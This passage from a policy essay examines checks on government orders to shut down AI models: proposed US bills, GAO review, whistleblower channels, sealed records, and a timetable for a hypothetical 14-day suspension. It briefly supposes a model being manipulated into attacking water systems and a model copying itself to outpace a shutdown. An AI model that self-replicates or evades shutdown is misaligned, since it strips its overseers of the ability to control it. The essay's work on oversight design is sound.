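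Oversight also depends on budgets and staff. The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to verify shutdowns, but by June 2026 the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would be a safer choice for AI emergencies than a department's inspector general, because the president cannot unilaterally dismiss its head. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether AI auditors are independent of the industry. Congress could also have GAO review every emergency order and guarantee it access to the secret evidence behind those orders.

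### Staff reports, records and publication

A civil servant who drafts an order, or an engineer who carries it out, may be the first to notice that the official reasons for it are false. California's frontier AI law protects some whistleblowers and lets companies and the public report incidents to the state's emergency services office, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state's panel also wants to protect contractors and former employees.

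The FRONTIER Act would open its own reporting channel to any member of the public, including employees. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill doesn't protect employees who lose their jobs for using it, though an earlier draft did. Congress should restore that protection and extend it to government staff. Whistleblowers with secret evidence also need someone with a clearance to talk to, such as GAO or the staff of the congressional intelligence committees, because otherwise they can't report it without committing a crime.

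None of these people can do much without records. The Kill Switch Act would make the company preserve the model's weights and operating data, but it puts no similar duty on the officials who give the order. General laws on government records would apply, though officials do not always follow them. In March 2025, senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat in which some messages were set to disappear. An emergency law could require the official who signs the order to send a sealed copy of it and the evidence to GAO immediately, so that nobody in her department could rewrite that copy later.

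Secrecy can be legitimate, because a detailed description of a flaw could help other attackers. But officials can't hide that a popular model has stopped working. They could publish the order's legal basis and end date within a day, and their reasons on a later date set in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to publish his reasons if he rescinded a provisional order early, but he wouldn't have to publish anything if he let it expire.

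### Who represents everyone else?

Under both House bills, only the developer could ask the department to reconsider, and the Kill Switch Act gives only the developer a specific right to go to court. A developer's interests only partly overlap with its users'. In June, Anthropic restored its service by making commitments to the government, and its customers had no part in that deal. One of them, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, had to sue separately.

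Congress could appoint a public advocate with a security clearance to argue for users in these hearings. Since 2015, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on independent lawyers in important cases. To find out quickly which hospitals, utilities and small businesses depended on the AI model, the public advocate would need a list made before the emergency.

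People abroad have even less protection. They cannot vote in American elections, they have few rights under the US Constitution outside the country, and the June order deliberately excluded them. Their own governments are their most practical representatives. The US government could notify an agreed list of allied governments when an order takes effect and let them request exemptions for essential services, without having to share its evidence. Users in countries without such an agreement would still depend on the company.

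A standing congressional committee would be the best place to compare orders over time, much as the Truman Committee followed war production. Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) instead calls for a bipartisan commission of public and private members, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. A commission could help write the law, but it would normally report and disband before officials had used the new powers.

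Democrats have promised many investigations after they take control of Congress in January. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, several committees may each see only part of an emergency.

### A 14-day suspension

Suppose US intelligence officers learn that a foreign group has found a way to make a popular model attack water systems. The developer needs two weeks to fix the flaw, and an official orders the model suspended until then. A month earlier, the developer's chief executive had refused a government contract. The order could be meant to protect water systems, but it could also be retaliation for the refusal, and the public cannot see the intelligence.

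The following timetable would let the official act quickly. The 72-hour limit comes from ARI's plan, and the other times are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes before | The official records the evidence, the milder options she rejected, the harm she expects from a shutdown, the agencies that will keep access and any financial interests. She phones an outside expert and notes his opinion. |
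| Hour 0 | The order takes effect. She tells the company, GAO, the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees and allied governments. GAO gets the sealed record. |
| Hour 24 | The government publishes her name, the model, the legal power, the general kind of danger and the end date. |
| Hour 72 | The order lapses unless she has asked a court to extend it. |
| Day 7 | The order lapses unless the court has upheld it. |
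| Day 14 | The order ends. A longer suspension needs new evidence and a vote in Congress. |
| Day 44 | The government publishes her reasons, without the details of the flaw. |
| Day 180 | GAO publishes its review and sets a date for releasing the rest. |

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Congress would hear about the order by day 3. The company might have to wait until day 40 for the result of a hearing, and no court could examine the evidence until the 14 days were over. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to report to Congress but sets no deadline.

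The checks differ in how much they would slow the official down:

| Check | Does it work with secret evidence? | Delay before the order | Use after the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | Yes | None | Ends the order automatically |
| Independent technical finding | Yes, with cleared experts | 10 minutes for a phone call; perhaps 15 hours for a proper study | Can justify or undermine an extension |
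| Approval by Congress | Poorly; few members would see it | Days, if required first | Best for renewals |
| Court review | Partly; a judge can read it privately | Hours or days, if required first | Can end the order within a week |
| Inspector general or GAO | Yes, with guaranteed access | None | Months later |
| Protected reports by staff | Yes, if a cleared person can receive them | None | At any time |
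| Preserved records | Yes, under seal | About 20 minutes | All the later reviewers need them |
| Delayed publication | Only after the secrecy ends | None | Weeks or months later |

Only the written record and the phone call have to come before the order to shut off a model, and they take about half an hour. Most of the other checks can wait until the model is off. If the model is copying itself, even half an hour could be too long, so the official should be able to give the order by phone and finish the record within the next hour.

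But a check that works afterwards can't prevent all the damage. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $82 million if it were taken offline for three days and $192 million for seven, compared with $1.2 billion for the FRONTIER Act's 45 days. A vindictive official could cost the company a week's revenue, or take its model offline just before an election. She would have to sign a false record to do so, though, knowing that GAO already had a copy and that her name would be public the next day.
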